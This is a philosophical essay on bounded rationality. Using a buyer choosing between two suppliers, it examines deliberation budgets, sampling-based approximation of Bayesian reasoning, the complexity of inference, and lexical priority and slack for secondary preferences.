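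Feelings can warn people that an answer may be wrong. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Yet people take longer over such puzzles, and feel less sure of their answers, than with similar puzzles that contain no trap. They seem to notice the risk of error without analyzing their own thinking. Thorstad argues that letting the quick answer stand may still be a reasonable way to manage one's thinking, because checking every quick answer would waste a lot of time on correct ones.

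An agent can therefore get some guidance without moving to a higher level of deliberation, but the buyer should be wary of relying on feelings for it. Oud and colleagues found that people tend to spend too long on close choices, so the feeling that a question is still open may be least reliable when the options are nearly tied. It is safer to choose a rule before starting to deliberate.

### Budgets for types of decision

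Kimball suggests that people could occasionally think carefully about how to make a type of decision they face often. Someone might spend one afternoon working out how long to compare prices on many later shopping trips. Weatherson replies that there are better things to do with a Saturday afternoon, and that the shopper David is rational as long as he shops the way he would after such an afternoon. That seems right for groceries, where long experience has probably given David good habits, but a buyer facing an unfamiliar kind of contract has no such habits.

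An afternoon of planning is worth more if the buyer can reuse the result. Suppose the buyer spends four hours, worth 0.8 units, on planning and then spends four hours on each contract instead of eight. The buyer gains 0.36 units per contract, so the planning is worthwhile only if the buyer has at least three contracts.

The table shows what the buyer might calculate in that time. It assumes that an hour is worth 0.2 units, that the suppliers' estimates start out equal, and that the error in an hour's reading is always twice the standard deviation of D.

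| Type of decision | Standard deviation of D | Best number of hours | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of samples | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small order | 3 | 1 | 0.34 |
| The contract with A or B | 10 | 4 | 2.02 |
| Large contract | 30 | 8 | 8.17 |
| Very large contract | 100 | 17 | 32.5 |

The best number of hours grows much more slowly than the stakes, only about quadrupling when the stakes rise from 10 to 100. Rough categories are good enough, since a buyer who spends four hours on a large contract still nets 7.66 units. Spending the same time on every purchase is worse, because four hours on a box of samples would lose the buyer about half a unit, and stopping after four hours on a very large contract would give up about five.

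Kimball also suggests optimizing within a model that is simpler than the truth. In Weatherson's version, David treats every undamaged can as certain to be safe, though he knows this is not quite true. As with milk that is well within its date, he has no practical way to check. The buyer's normal distribution is a similar simplification, and a good one as long as a more detailed model wouldn't improve the buyer's choices enough to justify the extra work.

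The buyer should also decide in advance what would justify going over the budget, such as a heavy cancellation fee or a report that one firm is close to bankruptcy. A continued tie between the suppliers should not count, because the budget already allows for that possibility.

A time budget needs occasional review, but a buyer who always stops after four hours never finds out what further analysis would have changed. The buyer can find out by occasionally spending eight hours on a contract and noting whether the extra four hours reverse the choice. Under the assumptions in the table, they would do so for one contract in six. Most reversals happen when the suppliers are close, so the average reversal gains only 2.6 units. This amounts to 0.44 units per contract, less than the 0.8 units the extra hours are worth. The buyer should therefore record how much each reversal gains as well as how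 often reversals happen, and raise the budget only if the average gain per contract exceeds the value of the extra time.

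## Whether approximating an ideal Bayesian justifies stopping early

A buyer who stops after four hours still does not know D, and may sign with the worse supplier. One could defend the buyer by saying that nobody is an ideal Bayesian and that four hours of analysis gets close enough. In steps, the defence is:

1. The right choice is the one that an ideal Bayesian with the agent's evidence and preferences would make.
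2. A bounded agent cannot always work out that choice, but it can approximate the ideal Bayesian's reasoning.
3. An agent that can only approximate the ideal may stop once its approximation is good enough.

The argument is appealing because it explains how people can fall short of the ideal without doing anything wrong. But it leaves out what people give up by continuing to calculate. If the buyer gave up nothing, they could keep improving the estimate and would have no reason to stop after four hours, however good the estimate already was.

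### Deciding from one sample

The best support for the argument comes from psychology. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) set out to explain an odd pattern in people's guesses. When people are told that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to guess its total baking time, their median guess is close to what an ideal Bayesian who knew the true range of baking times would predict. But the individual guesses are about as spread out as the possible baking times. It looks as if each person thinks of one plausible cake and reports its baking time.

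Vul and colleagues asked how much an agent loses by deciding this way. Suppose there are two possible answers and exactly one is correct. An ideal Bayesian would work out that one of them has a probability p of at least 0.5, choose it, and be right with probability p. The sampling agent cannot calculate p. It imagines some possible states of the world, drawing each as often as its probability warrants, and chooses the answer that is correct in most of them. If q is the probability that most of the samples favour the likelier answer, the agent is right with probability

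q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

When p is 0.7 and the agent takes one sample, q is also 0.7, so the agent is right with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three samples, q rises to 0.784, and the agent is right with probability of about 0.61.

| Probability of the likelier answer | One sample | Majority of three | Majority of five | Ideal Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
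| 0.7 | 58% | 61% | 63% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

At a probability of 0.5, extra samples don't improve accuracy, because even the ideal Bayesian can only guess. Near 1, the first sample almost always gives the right answer. Extra samples help most at around 0.7, but even there accuracy rises slowly, taking 23 samples to reach 69 percent.

The agent does not know p in advance. If it treats every value as equally plausible, it can expect to be right 67 percent of the time with one sample, 70 percent with three and 71 percent with five. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time and the ideal Bayesian 75 percent, so a single sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

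That figure shows that one sample gets fairly close to the ideal. To show that the agent should stop there, Vul and colleagues had to account for time. Suppose carrying out a decision takes ten seconds, imagining a sample takes one second, and every correct decision earns a point. In an hour, an agent that guesses makes 360 decisions and gets about 180 right. With one sample each, it makes 327 decisions and gets 218 right. With three it gets 194 right, and with five only 171, so the most accurate of these methods scores lowest. But if a sample took a hundredth of a second, the best number would be 17, even though one sample would be just as close to the ideal as before.

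The results hold up well when Vul and colleagues change the task. An agent that stops as soon as one answer is far enough ahead takes about as many samples on average as one that fixes the number beforehand. With up to 32 possible answers, one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times, though the best number can reach 75 when samples are very quick. For choices along a scale, they compare sampling to aiming a ball of paper at a bin. Aiming is worthwhile from across a room, but pointless from the top of the Empire State Building and unnecessary from an inch above the bin.

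People also seem to adjust how much they sample to the stakes. Across 25 earlier experiments, participants behaved as if they took more samples when a better method of choosing would have earned them more money, with a correlation of 0.61. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

The 0.5 in the table's first row is the ideal Bayesian's probability, which remains after the agent has finished every calculation. The buyer also gives each supplier a 50 percent chance of being better, but hasn't finished calculating, so the row doesn't show that more thought would be useless to the buyer. The first hour of analysis is worth 1.78 units because it would probably move the buyer's estimate away from 50 percent.

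Counting correct answers also doesn't measure how bad the wrong ones are. Vul and colleagues discuss Russian roulette, with one bullet in a revolver's six chambers. An agent that imagines one spin has a five-in-six chance of missing the bullet, in which case it would pull the trigger. Even ten imagined spins have a 16 percent chance of all missing it. One remedy is to imagine extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that people do something like this, and that overestimating memorable disasters may be a rational use of limited time. A buyer who thinks through only one or two futures for each supplier should include a bankruptcy among them.

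### When approximating is also hard

The calculations in *One and Done?* assume that the agent can draw samples from exactly the probabilities an ideal Bayesian would have. Vul and colleagues suggest that considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation. They also accept that producing one exact sample may require a long calculation, and computer scientists have shown how long it can be.

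They usually study the problem in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it. It also includes the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. The buyer might draw one where a strike makes late deliveries more likely and a shortage of cash makes both strikes and defects more likely. Inference means calculating the probability of something unobserved, such as the shortage of cash, from something observed, such as late deliveries.

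Exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and accepting a rough answer does not avoid the difficulty in general. According to Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee to estimate a probability given some evidence to within any fixed error below 0.5, unless P = NP. (If P equalled NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and few computer scientists believe this.) Always answering 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so no quick method can guarantee to improve on that answer by a fixed margin in every network, even when there is only one piece of evidence and no variable has more than three direct causes.

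To see why, suppose a fair coin flip sets each of the n variables in a logical formula to true or false. A bell rings if the formula comes out true or if a separate fault occurs, which has a probability of 1 in 4ⁿ. The problem is to find the probability that the fault occurred, given that the bell rang.

If no combination of coin tosses makes the formula true, only the fault could have rung the bell, so the fault's probability is 1. If at least one combination works, the formula comes out true with a probability of at least 1 in 2ⁿ. The fault was much less likely than that beforehand, so its probability after the bell rings is close to 0. Estimating this probability to within 0.49 would therefore show whether the formula can be true, except perhaps for very short formulas. Determining whether a formula can be true is NP-hard.

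The same example shows how sampling can be slow. A simple way to sample from a network is to simulate it from causes to effects and discard every run that does not match the evidence. If the evidence had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the agent needs about a million runs to get one usable sample, so "One and done" can take a very long time.

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) used these results to argue against psychologists who say that the mind copes with hard Bayesian calculations by approximating them. When the task is to find the most probable explanation of some evidence, it is NP-hard even to find one that is nearly as probable, or one whose probability reaches any chosen level between 0 and 1. Approximate methods often run quickly and do well in practice, but Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij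 attribute this to easy inputs, and say that psychologists who rely on these methods should specify which inputs are easy.

Several restrictions make inference easier. Discarding runs that don't match the evidence works well when the evidence was not too improbable. Other sampling methods are quick when there are few pieces of evidence and no variable's probabilities vary too widely with its causes. The second condition excludes causes that make an effect nearly certain or nearly impossible. Exact inference is quick if each variable has few possible values and the network has a small treewidth, which measures how far its connections are from forming a tree. With a thousand yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 3, a standard method needs tables with about 16,000 entries in total, although the variables have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

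The comparison between A and B is probably one of the easy cases, since price, defects and delivery records affect the value of a contract more or less separately. A buyer who wants to know how a shortage would spread through two hundred firms that supply one another may face a much harder problem. Step 2 therefore holds for some problems and fails for others. But the agent does not have to keep calculating where it fails. If that buyer has a deadline today, they should choose today even though they have not come close to the ideal Bayesian's answer, so approximating the ideal cannot be what justifies stopping.

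### What survives the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some claims about the difficulty of inference relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also describes how to count the combinations of values that make a formula true, a problem closely related to computing exact probabilities in a network.

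The NP-hardness results still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is on the order of n × log log n / √(log n), whereas the hypothesis required at least a constant times n. This is an improvement but still very far from polynomial time. Results derived from the hypothesis have lost their proofs, but Fortnow notes that some may still be true.

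In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) argued that small treewidth is necessary as well as sufficient for quick inference, in the sense that no polynomial-time method could handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth. Their argument for necessity assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An algorithm for 3-SAT has since refuted that hypothesis without showing that P = NP, a possibility they had noted, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. Their argument for sufficiency is unaffected, because it consists of a method that works.

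A related result still holds for networks of yes-or-no variables that can be drawn without lines crossing. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, proved that no class of such networks with unlimited treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. They assumed only a somewhat stronger version of P ≠ NP, which the new algorithms do not cast doubt on, though sharper versions of their result did use the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An agent looking for easy cases therefore still has good reason to look for small treewidth, but less reason than before to think that all easy cases have it.

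### Fewer mistakes and a worse choice

Even if an agent can get closer to the ideal, it may not choose better as a result. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described a version of this problem in economics in 1956, in their theory of the second best. If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

The same can happen to the buyer. Suppose a complete calculation would give D = 2, so A is slightly better. In a hurried analysis, the buyer overlooks a discount that makes A 6 units better and a history of defects that makes A 5 units worse. The estimate is 2 − 6 + 5 = 1, which still favours A. With another hour, the buyer finds the defects but not the discount. The estimate falls to −4, so the buyer signs with B and ends up 2 units worse off than with A, despite having corrected one of the two mistakes.

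Correcting one of the buyer's mistakes still improves the choice on average if the mistakes are independent and as likely to favour one supplier as the other. Correcting a mistake is most dangerous when it compensates for another. For example, someone who always underestimates delivery times may have learned to add a week for safety. If they drop the extra week because nothing in the figures supports it, they will reason more like an ideal Bayesian in that respect, but they will run out of parts.

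Philosophers working on this question have studied coherence more closely than any other part of the ideal. Suppose the buyer is 60 percent confident that A will deliver on time and 60 percent confident that it will not. An ideal Bayesian's two credences would add to 100 percent. This buyer would regard 60p as a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if A is on time, and for another that pays £1 if A is late. Buying both costs £1.20 and returns £1, whatever happens.

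Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argued in *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018) that an agent can benefit from reducing its incoherence even if it never becomes fully coherent. If the buyer lowers both credences to 55 percent, the certain loss falls from 20p to 10p. The credences also become more accurate, whether or not A delivers on time. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one). It falls from 0.52 to 0.505, and would fall to 0.5 if both credences were 50 percent.

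Moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences guarantees this benefit, but moving towards other coherent credences does not. The buyer could also become coherent by being 95 percent confident that A will be on time and 5 percent confident that it will be late. That removes the certain loss, but if A is late, the inaccuracy is 1.805, more than three times its starting value. Approximating coherence in the right way is therefore worthwhile, but the buyer cannot use it to determine which supplier is better or whether to spend another hour finding out.

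### Dr. Jill without time to calculate

Weatherson has a more basic objection, which applies to step 1. On this view, doing well under a limitation is a different problem from doing well without it, and their solutions need not be similar.

Dr. Jill's case shows this if we change the reason for her ignorance. Suppose her notes do imply which of drugs A and C is the cure, but working it out would take a week and she has to prescribe today. An ideal Bayesian with the same notes would prescribe the cure, but Dr. Jill should prescribe B, which is worth 75 and which the ideal Bayesian would certainly reject. If she tried to match the ideal Bayesian's choice, she would toss a coin between A and C, with an even chance of succeeding but an expected utility of 0.

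So the ideal Bayesian's choice is not always a sensible target for someone who cannot calculate it. Another weakness of Step 1 is that an agent's beliefs and values may not determine a single right choice. A defender of the argument could answer that Dr. Jill should approximate the value of the ideal Bayesian's choice instead of the choice itself. Prescribing B gets 75 of the possible 100 units, which is much closer to the ideal than 0. This is a good reply, but it changes what "approximate" means.

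"Approximating" an ideal Bayesian has several meanings in this debate, and an agent can do it in one sense but not another. In *One and Done?*, an agent that estimated p from its single sample would get 0 or 1, a terrible approximation to 0.7. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 samples to be "morally certain" of such a probability. Yet the agent's choices can be nearly as good as the ideal Bayesian's, because it needs to know only which answer is more likely. A closer estimate can also lead to a worse choice. If D is 2, an estimate of −1 is closer than an estimate of 10, but an agent relying on it would choose the wrong supplier.

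The philosopher Arnon Levy doubts that any of this supports the view that people are Bayesians at heart. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?* (2023), he calls the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality "simply mistaken" on a reasonable understanding of approximation. He treats the claim that the brain is rational given its limited resources as a separate reply. In *Approximating Bayes?* (2025), he considers three possible meanings of approximating one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each. Levy is writing about cognitive science, not about when to stop deliberating, but separating the two replies is just as useful here, because a person can use their time well without doing anything that resembles Bayesian inference, as a fielder does when catching a ball.

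### Measuring closeness in utility

If closeness means closeness in expected utility, it does help the agent decide when to stop. The gap between choosing now and choosing after a perfect calculation is the value of that calculation. If the gap is smaller than the utility lost by calculating for an hour, as it was when A had a 20-unit lead, the buyer should stop. This part of the approximation argument is sound, but only because it compares the gap with the loss from an hour of calculation.

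When the gap is larger than the cost of the next step, its size alone does not determine whether to stop. The buyer's best fixed plan was four hours, which on average leaves a gap of 1.17 units, almost six times the cost of an hour. A fifth hour would close only 0.15 units of that gap, less than the hour costs. If an hour cost 0.01 units instead, the estimate after four hours would be just as close to the ideal, but the best plan would be about 25 hours, and stopping after four would give up about two thirds of a unit.

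Whether to stop early depends on how quickly further calculation would close the gap to the ideal, and how much time and effort it would take. A method that is certain to reach the ideal eventually may be a poor choice for someone in a hurry. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a standard called calculative rationality, which an agent meets if it could in principle compute the best action, however long that took. In the earlier choice, where the likelier answer has a probability of 0.7, a quick rule of thumb that is right 64 percent of the time does better than the majority of five samples. With more samples, the majority would approach the ideal Bayesian's 70 percent, which the rule never will, but an agent with time for only five samples should use the rule.

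The agent also has to know roughly how far its answer is from the ideal Bayesian's. It cannot compare the two directly, because if it knew the ideal Bayesian's answer it would adopt it. For hard problems, Dagum and Luby's result means that it may not be able to get a guarantee on the size of the gap either. The buyer can instead judge the gap from the errors in past estimates. Without a record of those errors, the buyer may decide that an estimate is good enough only because they are tired of reading the files.

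### Rational or only excusable

Suppose the buyer was right to stop on these grounds, signed with B, and D was 4. Some would say that stopping was rational, while others would say that the buyer fell short of what rationality requires but had a good excuse.

In a 1921 footnote to his example of a boy picking berries, Frank Knight wrote that when deliberation costs more than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Weatherson finds this almost incoherent, because doing the rational thing cannot really be irrational. He offers two readings. On the first, loosely based on the work of the philosopher David Christensen, a limited agent will be irrational in some way whatever it does, and can only choose the least irrational course. On the second, which Weatherson thinks is closer to what Knight meant, "rational" just means choosing as the perfect calculator of economic theory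 does, and Knight's point is that people do better in the long run if they don't always choose that way.

On the first reading, the ideal remains a requirement and the buyer needs an excuse for not meeting it. This position is consistent, but it has trouble telling good stopping from bad. A buyer who stops after four hours and one who stops after ten minutes both fall short of the ideal Bayesian. Neither could have matched it, so if that inability excuses one, it excuses the other. To explain why four hours was better, we have to weigh the benefits of further analysis against its drawbacks. If the drawbacks are greater, the buyer who stops seems to need no excuse. An excuse is more natural for a buyer who should have continued but had a migraine.

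Thorstad judges the decision to stop separately from the choice of supplier, and reaches a similar conclusion without giving up the ideal altogether. In *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), he defends a broadly consequentialist account of inquiry, on which how an agent should inquire depends on the value of the results. By that standard, the buyer was rational to stop, even though stopping led to a choice that Thorstad would criticise.

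The philosopher Thomas Icard, in *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), reverses the order of the approximation argument. He starts with a standard of rationality for agents that use up resources when they compute, similar to bounded optimality, and then asks when an approximately Bayesian agent would meet it. An agent that uses its limited resources well may or may not resemble an ideal Bayesian. This order seems better, because we can judge Dr. Jill's prescription and the fielder's trick rational without first having to show that either is close to the ideal.

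The ideal Bayesian's choice still matters to the buyer after the decision. If the buyer learns a week later that A is 4 units better, and the contract with B allows a switch for 1 unit, they should switch. They may reasonably regret the week with B, but the discovery is not evidence that stopping after four hours was a mistake, since they knew from the start that a four-hour analysis would sometimes pick the worse supplier.

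## Using secondary preferences to decide

Once the buyer has good reason to stop calculating, the fact that B is a local firm may still affect the choice. How it should do so depends on what the buyer would give up to support a local firm. A buyer who would accept a slightly worse contract gives that preference a finite weight. Cost, quality and reliability have lexical priority over location if the buyer considers location only when the suppliers are equal on all three, and so would not accept even the smallest loss for it. The term comes from dictionaries, which use the second letter of a word only to order words that share the first.

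### Preferences with a finite weight

If B's being local is worth 1 unit to the buyer, the buyer should subtract 1 from D, which lowers D's mean from 0 to −1. B then has the higher expected utility, so there is no tie to break.

The preference also makes analysis less valuable, because the analysis now has to overcome B's lead before it can change the choice. A perfect calculation is worth

10 × [φ(0.1) − 0.1 × Φ(−0.1)] = 3.51 units,

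down from 3.99. The value of the first hour falls from 1.78 to 1.33. The best fixed plan is still four hours of analysis, although its net gain over choosing immediately falls from 2.02 to 1.55.

A buyer who sets aside a preference of this kind until there is a tie will therefore sometimes choose wrongly. For example, if A is ahead by 0.4 units in the analysis, counting B's location puts B ahead by 0.6. It is also a mistake to count the preference twice, by including it in the estimates and then using it again to break a tie.

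Many so-called tie-breakers probably carry some weight even when the options aren't tied. Someone may say that colour would only decide between two otherwise equal cars, yet be willing to pay £50 more for the blue one.

### Lexical priority

The standard theory does not allow lexical priority. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. One of these, the continuity or Archimedean axiom, requires that every preference can be traded off against every other at some rate. Academian explains that, on the harshest reading, someone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green ones.

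In 1952 Melvin Hausner worked out what happens without this axiom. The agent has a list of utilities instead of one, and compares options by the first on the list, turning to the next only if the first comes out equal. With two utilities, the agent prefers a to b if

EU₁(a) > EU₁(b), or EU₁(a) = EU₁(b) and EU₂(a) > EU₂(b).

Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a simpler derivation that explains the ranking by sorting the gaps between options into classes. Roughly, two gaps are in the same class if a large enough chance of one can make up for a small enough chance of the other. The gap between red and green socks is in a lower class than the gap between death and immortality if no chance of the first, however large, can make up for any chance of the second, however small.

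Probably few people have preferences like this. One reader of Academian's post objected that a chain of intermediate goods will always connect the trivial thing to the important one. Warmer socks are worth some comfort, enough comfort is worth a mild cold, and avoiding enough colds is worth a tiny risk of death. If a person will trade each of these for the next at some rate, they will also trade socks for a risk of death at some rate. Someone with lexical priorities must refuse at least one of these trades, and it is hard to say which.

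Lexical priority makes more sense as a rule that someone else imposes. The buyer's firm might forbid favouring local businesses except when bids are equal. The buyer may privately think a local supplier is worth a unit or two, but has no authority to spend the firm's money on that preference.

### Socks and immortality

Academian proposed that an agent could have one utility function for a "Big" context, which includes immortality and human extinction, and another for a "Small" context, which includes only socks and ice cream. The agent would maximize expected utility in the Big context and consult the Small one only when two gambles had equal expected utility in the Big one.

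Several readers objected that this would almost never happen. Nearly everything an agent does slightly changes the probability of something important, and under lexical priority any such change decides the choice. One reader imagined giving an agent a wrapped box containing something it wants only as a secondary preference. The agent would never open the box, because it would prefer to flap its arms in the hope that the butterfly effect would make its main goal very slightly more likely.

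The commenter CronoDAS suggested that noise might let secondary preferences affect decisions. In theory, a cup of coffee never quite cools to room temperature, but the remaining difference soon becomes too small for any thermometer to distinguish from random fluctuations. Similarly, if the difference between two options in the Big context is smaller than the error in the agent's estimates, the agent can't tell which is better, so it might as well let its preference about socks decide.

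Academian replied that this works only if the agent knows that more thought would not remove the noise. Otherwise it should "keep thinking", in case it is giving up something important. Academian then added an exception for deadlines, using the example of two eBay auctions for socks of different colours that end at the same time. If someone waiting to bid at the last moment runs out of time before working out which colour gives the better chance of immortality, it would not be irrational to bid for the colour they like. Academian thought such cases were rare and unimportant enough that people can normally use the standard theory.

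### When to keep thinking

When the buyer's estimates are equal, signing with B and tossing a coin are equally good for the firm, but four hours of analysis would be 2.02 units better than either. So Academian was right that a free tie-breaker is not a reason to stop analyzing.

Whether the agent should keep thinking depends on what it gives up by doing so. Suppose the analysis takes up only the buyer's own evenings, and the buyer gives the firm's interests lexical priority over them. The buyer should then continue as long as another hour has any chance of improving the contract, which could be forever. If the mean of D were still 0 after 1,000 hours of readings, another hour would be worth about 0.008 units, which for this buyer outweighs any number of evenings.

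In practice, calculation nearly always detracts from the main aim too. The firm pays for the buyer's time, and it may run out of parts while the buyer deliberates. Someone who wants to live for ever and spends an hour thinking about socks has an hour less for exercise. Like any other agent, a lexical agent should therefore stop when the loss to its main aim from another step exceeds the expected improvement. A deadline is an extreme case, in which one more minute of thought would lose everything.

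But the argument from noise and deadlines fails here, because a good reason to stop calculating does not make the estimates equal. After four hours of analysis, the chance that the mean of D is within a hundredth of a unit of 0 is only about one in 900. If the mean is 0.3, A has the higher estimate, and a buyer who gives the main aim lexical priority must sign with A, however large the error. Likewise, if the bidder's unfinished reasoning suggests that green socks are even a trillionth more favourable to immortality, they must bid for green.

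The comparison with coffee is misleading for the same reason. Two temperatures that no thermometer can tell apart are the same for all practical purposes, but two suppliers may well differ by ten units even when the buyer cannot tell which is better.

### When a secondary preference can act

For an agent with precise credences, a secondary preference under lexical priority can decide only if the estimates for the main aim are exactly equal. This sometimes happens, most obviously when the agent has no information that favours either option. The buyer was in this position before opening the files. Almost everyone who chooses between red and green socks is in it too. They can imagine either dye shortening their life, but have no reason to think one more likely to do so than the other. Looking for a reason would take time from better ways of staying alive, so they may as well take the colour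 they like. A secondary preference therefore tends to decide the choices that the agent has thought about least, since almost any relevant thought would make one estimate slightly higher.

Exact ties are also common when the main aim can be met only to a few different degrees. Another example from the discussion was an AI whose main goal is to make a light as bright as possible and secondary goal is to make it redder. If the AI knows the light is already as bright as it can be, it can turn to the colour. Similarly, if the buyer's firm requires a safety certificate and both suppliers hold it, they tie on that requirement. But uncertainty can bring the problem back. If the main aim is to avoid a dangerous failure, and the estimated risk is 0.11 percent with A and 0.12 percent with B, a lexical agent must take A.

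An agent's estimates may also be too coarse to differ. Suppose that after four hours the buyer can estimate the difference between the suppliers only to the nearest five units. About 28 percent of such contracts would end in a tie, and the buyer could give all of those to the local firm without losing anything compared with tossing a coin. If the buyer instead had a finer estimate and chose to round it, the buyer would treat some contracts as ties despite knowing that A was ahead. This would lose 0.17 units per contract on average, and the buyer would no longer be giving the main aim lexical priority.

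The remaining possibility is that the agent's beliefs or values do not determine how the options compare on the main aim. Even then, a ranked list of considerations can rule out some options.

### Slack

Engineers who program machines to pursue several aims often relax lexical priority deliberately. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call a strict ordering "too rigid" because it rules out, for example, accepting a minimal risk in return for a large saving. They add slack, a fixed amount of the main aim that the agent may give up. The agent then chooses as follows:

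1. It finds the best result it can get on the main aim.
2. It discards every option that falls short of this by more than the slack.
3. It takes whichever remaining option is best on the next aim.

Their main example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. A tired driver should stay on those roads as much as possible and not leave them to save time. A driver who is not tired should mainly try to arrive quickly, but might accept a slightly longer journey to do less of the driving.

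Small sacrifices can add up over a journey. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, giving up an amount η at every step loses at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η / (1 − γ). Wray and colleagues therefore limit the sacrifice at each step to (1 − γ) times the total slack. If γ is 0.9 and the driver is willing to lose ten minutes altogether, they can give up one minute at each decision.

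This guarantee is safe but may be far too cautious. According to Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, dividing the slack among the steps can lead to a plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead apply the slack once, to the whole plan, but then the best plan can be to choose at random. Suppose one route has a main cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, and the other has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, the best plan is to take the second route with a probability of 30 percent, which lowers the average secondary cost from 1 to 0.7. By the same reasoning, a buyer with a slack of 1 unit who found A ahead by 4 would sign with B one time in four, whereas an expected-utility maximizer would always sign with A.

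Slack can stop an agent from ever achieving its main aim. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this failure for both absolute slack (a fixed amount) and relative slack (a proportion). It could happen if the slack resets at every step. Arriving one step later is always a small loss, so the agent could keep putting off its arrival indefinitely.

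Relative slack has another problem when the main aim is a utility, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. If A is worth 40 units and B is worth 37, a slack of 5 percent is 2 units, and B is excluded. If we move the zero so that the same suppliers are worth 100 and 97, the slack becomes 5 units and B is allowed. Relative slack works well enough for quantities with a natural zero, such as distances or prices. *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering* (Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) uses it for sorting data into groups, and optimization software commonly offers both kinds of slack.

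Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar allowance for a different purpose. Their programs learn by trial and error to maximize one reward and, among the ways of doing that, to maximize a second. Learned estimates for two equally good actions will seldom match exactly, so the program treats actions as tied if their estimates differ by no more than a small tolerance. They prove that it eventually learns the lexically best behaviour if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than every true difference between actions. (Read literally, this leaves no exact ties for the second reward to break, so it presumably refers only to differences other than zero.)

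Skalse and colleagues admit that nobody can generally know in advance how small the tolerance has to be, but they show that with any tolerance τ, the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ / (1 − γ), the same sum as for the driver.

A tolerance of this kind makes sense because the program keeps learning. As its estimates improve, true ties stay within the tolerance and real differences emerge. The buyer's estimates, however, stop improving after four hours, when the standard deviation of D is still about 7 units. A tolerance of 7 units would cover the typical error, but it would also make the buyer ignore many real differences, since by the buyer's original belief about half of all pairs of suppliers differ by less than that.

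For a simple choice like the buyer's, allowing slack is equivalent to giving the secondary preference a finite weight. With a slack of 3 units, the buyer signs with B unless A is more than 3 units ahead. A buyer who thinks a local firm is worth 3 units makes the same choice. Compared with always taking the supplier that is ahead after four hours, this rule would change about one contract in six and lose 0.24 units of the main aim per contract on average.

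Slack and weights can lead to different choices when the secondary preference is a matter of degree. Under the slack rule, the buyer would give up as much as 3 units for a nearer supplier, whether it is ten miles nearer or ten yards nearer. With a finite weight, the buyer never gives up more than the difference in distance is worth.

### Choosing in a circle

Slack can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent with a slack of 1.5 compares three options in pairs, and their values on the main and secondary aims are P (2, 0), Q (1, 1) and R (0, 2). The agent prefers Q to P and R to Q, because each pair differs by only 1 on the main aim and the secondary aim decides. But it prefers P to R, because they differ by 2 on the main aim, which exceeds the slack.

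- P and Q differ by only 1 on the main aim, so the secondary aim decides, and the agent prefers Q.
- Q and R also differ by only 1, so the agent prefers R.
- P and R differ by 2, which is more than the slack, so the agent prefers P.

The agent prefers Q to P, R to Q and P to R. If it starts with P and will pay a little to swap what it has for something it prefers, someone could charge it to swap P for Q, then Q for R, then R for P. It would end up with P again and less money.

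The psychologist Duncan Luce discussed the underlying difficulty in 1956. If each cup of coffee in a long row has very slightly more sugar than the last, a person may be unable to taste the difference between any two neighbours and still strongly prefer the first cup to the last. In 1969 Amos Tversky found that some people made circular choices among gambles arranged in this way, where each gamble offered a slightly larger prize than the one before and a slightly smaller chance of winning it. They chose the larger prize when the chances were close, but the better chance when comparing gambles from opposite ends of the series.

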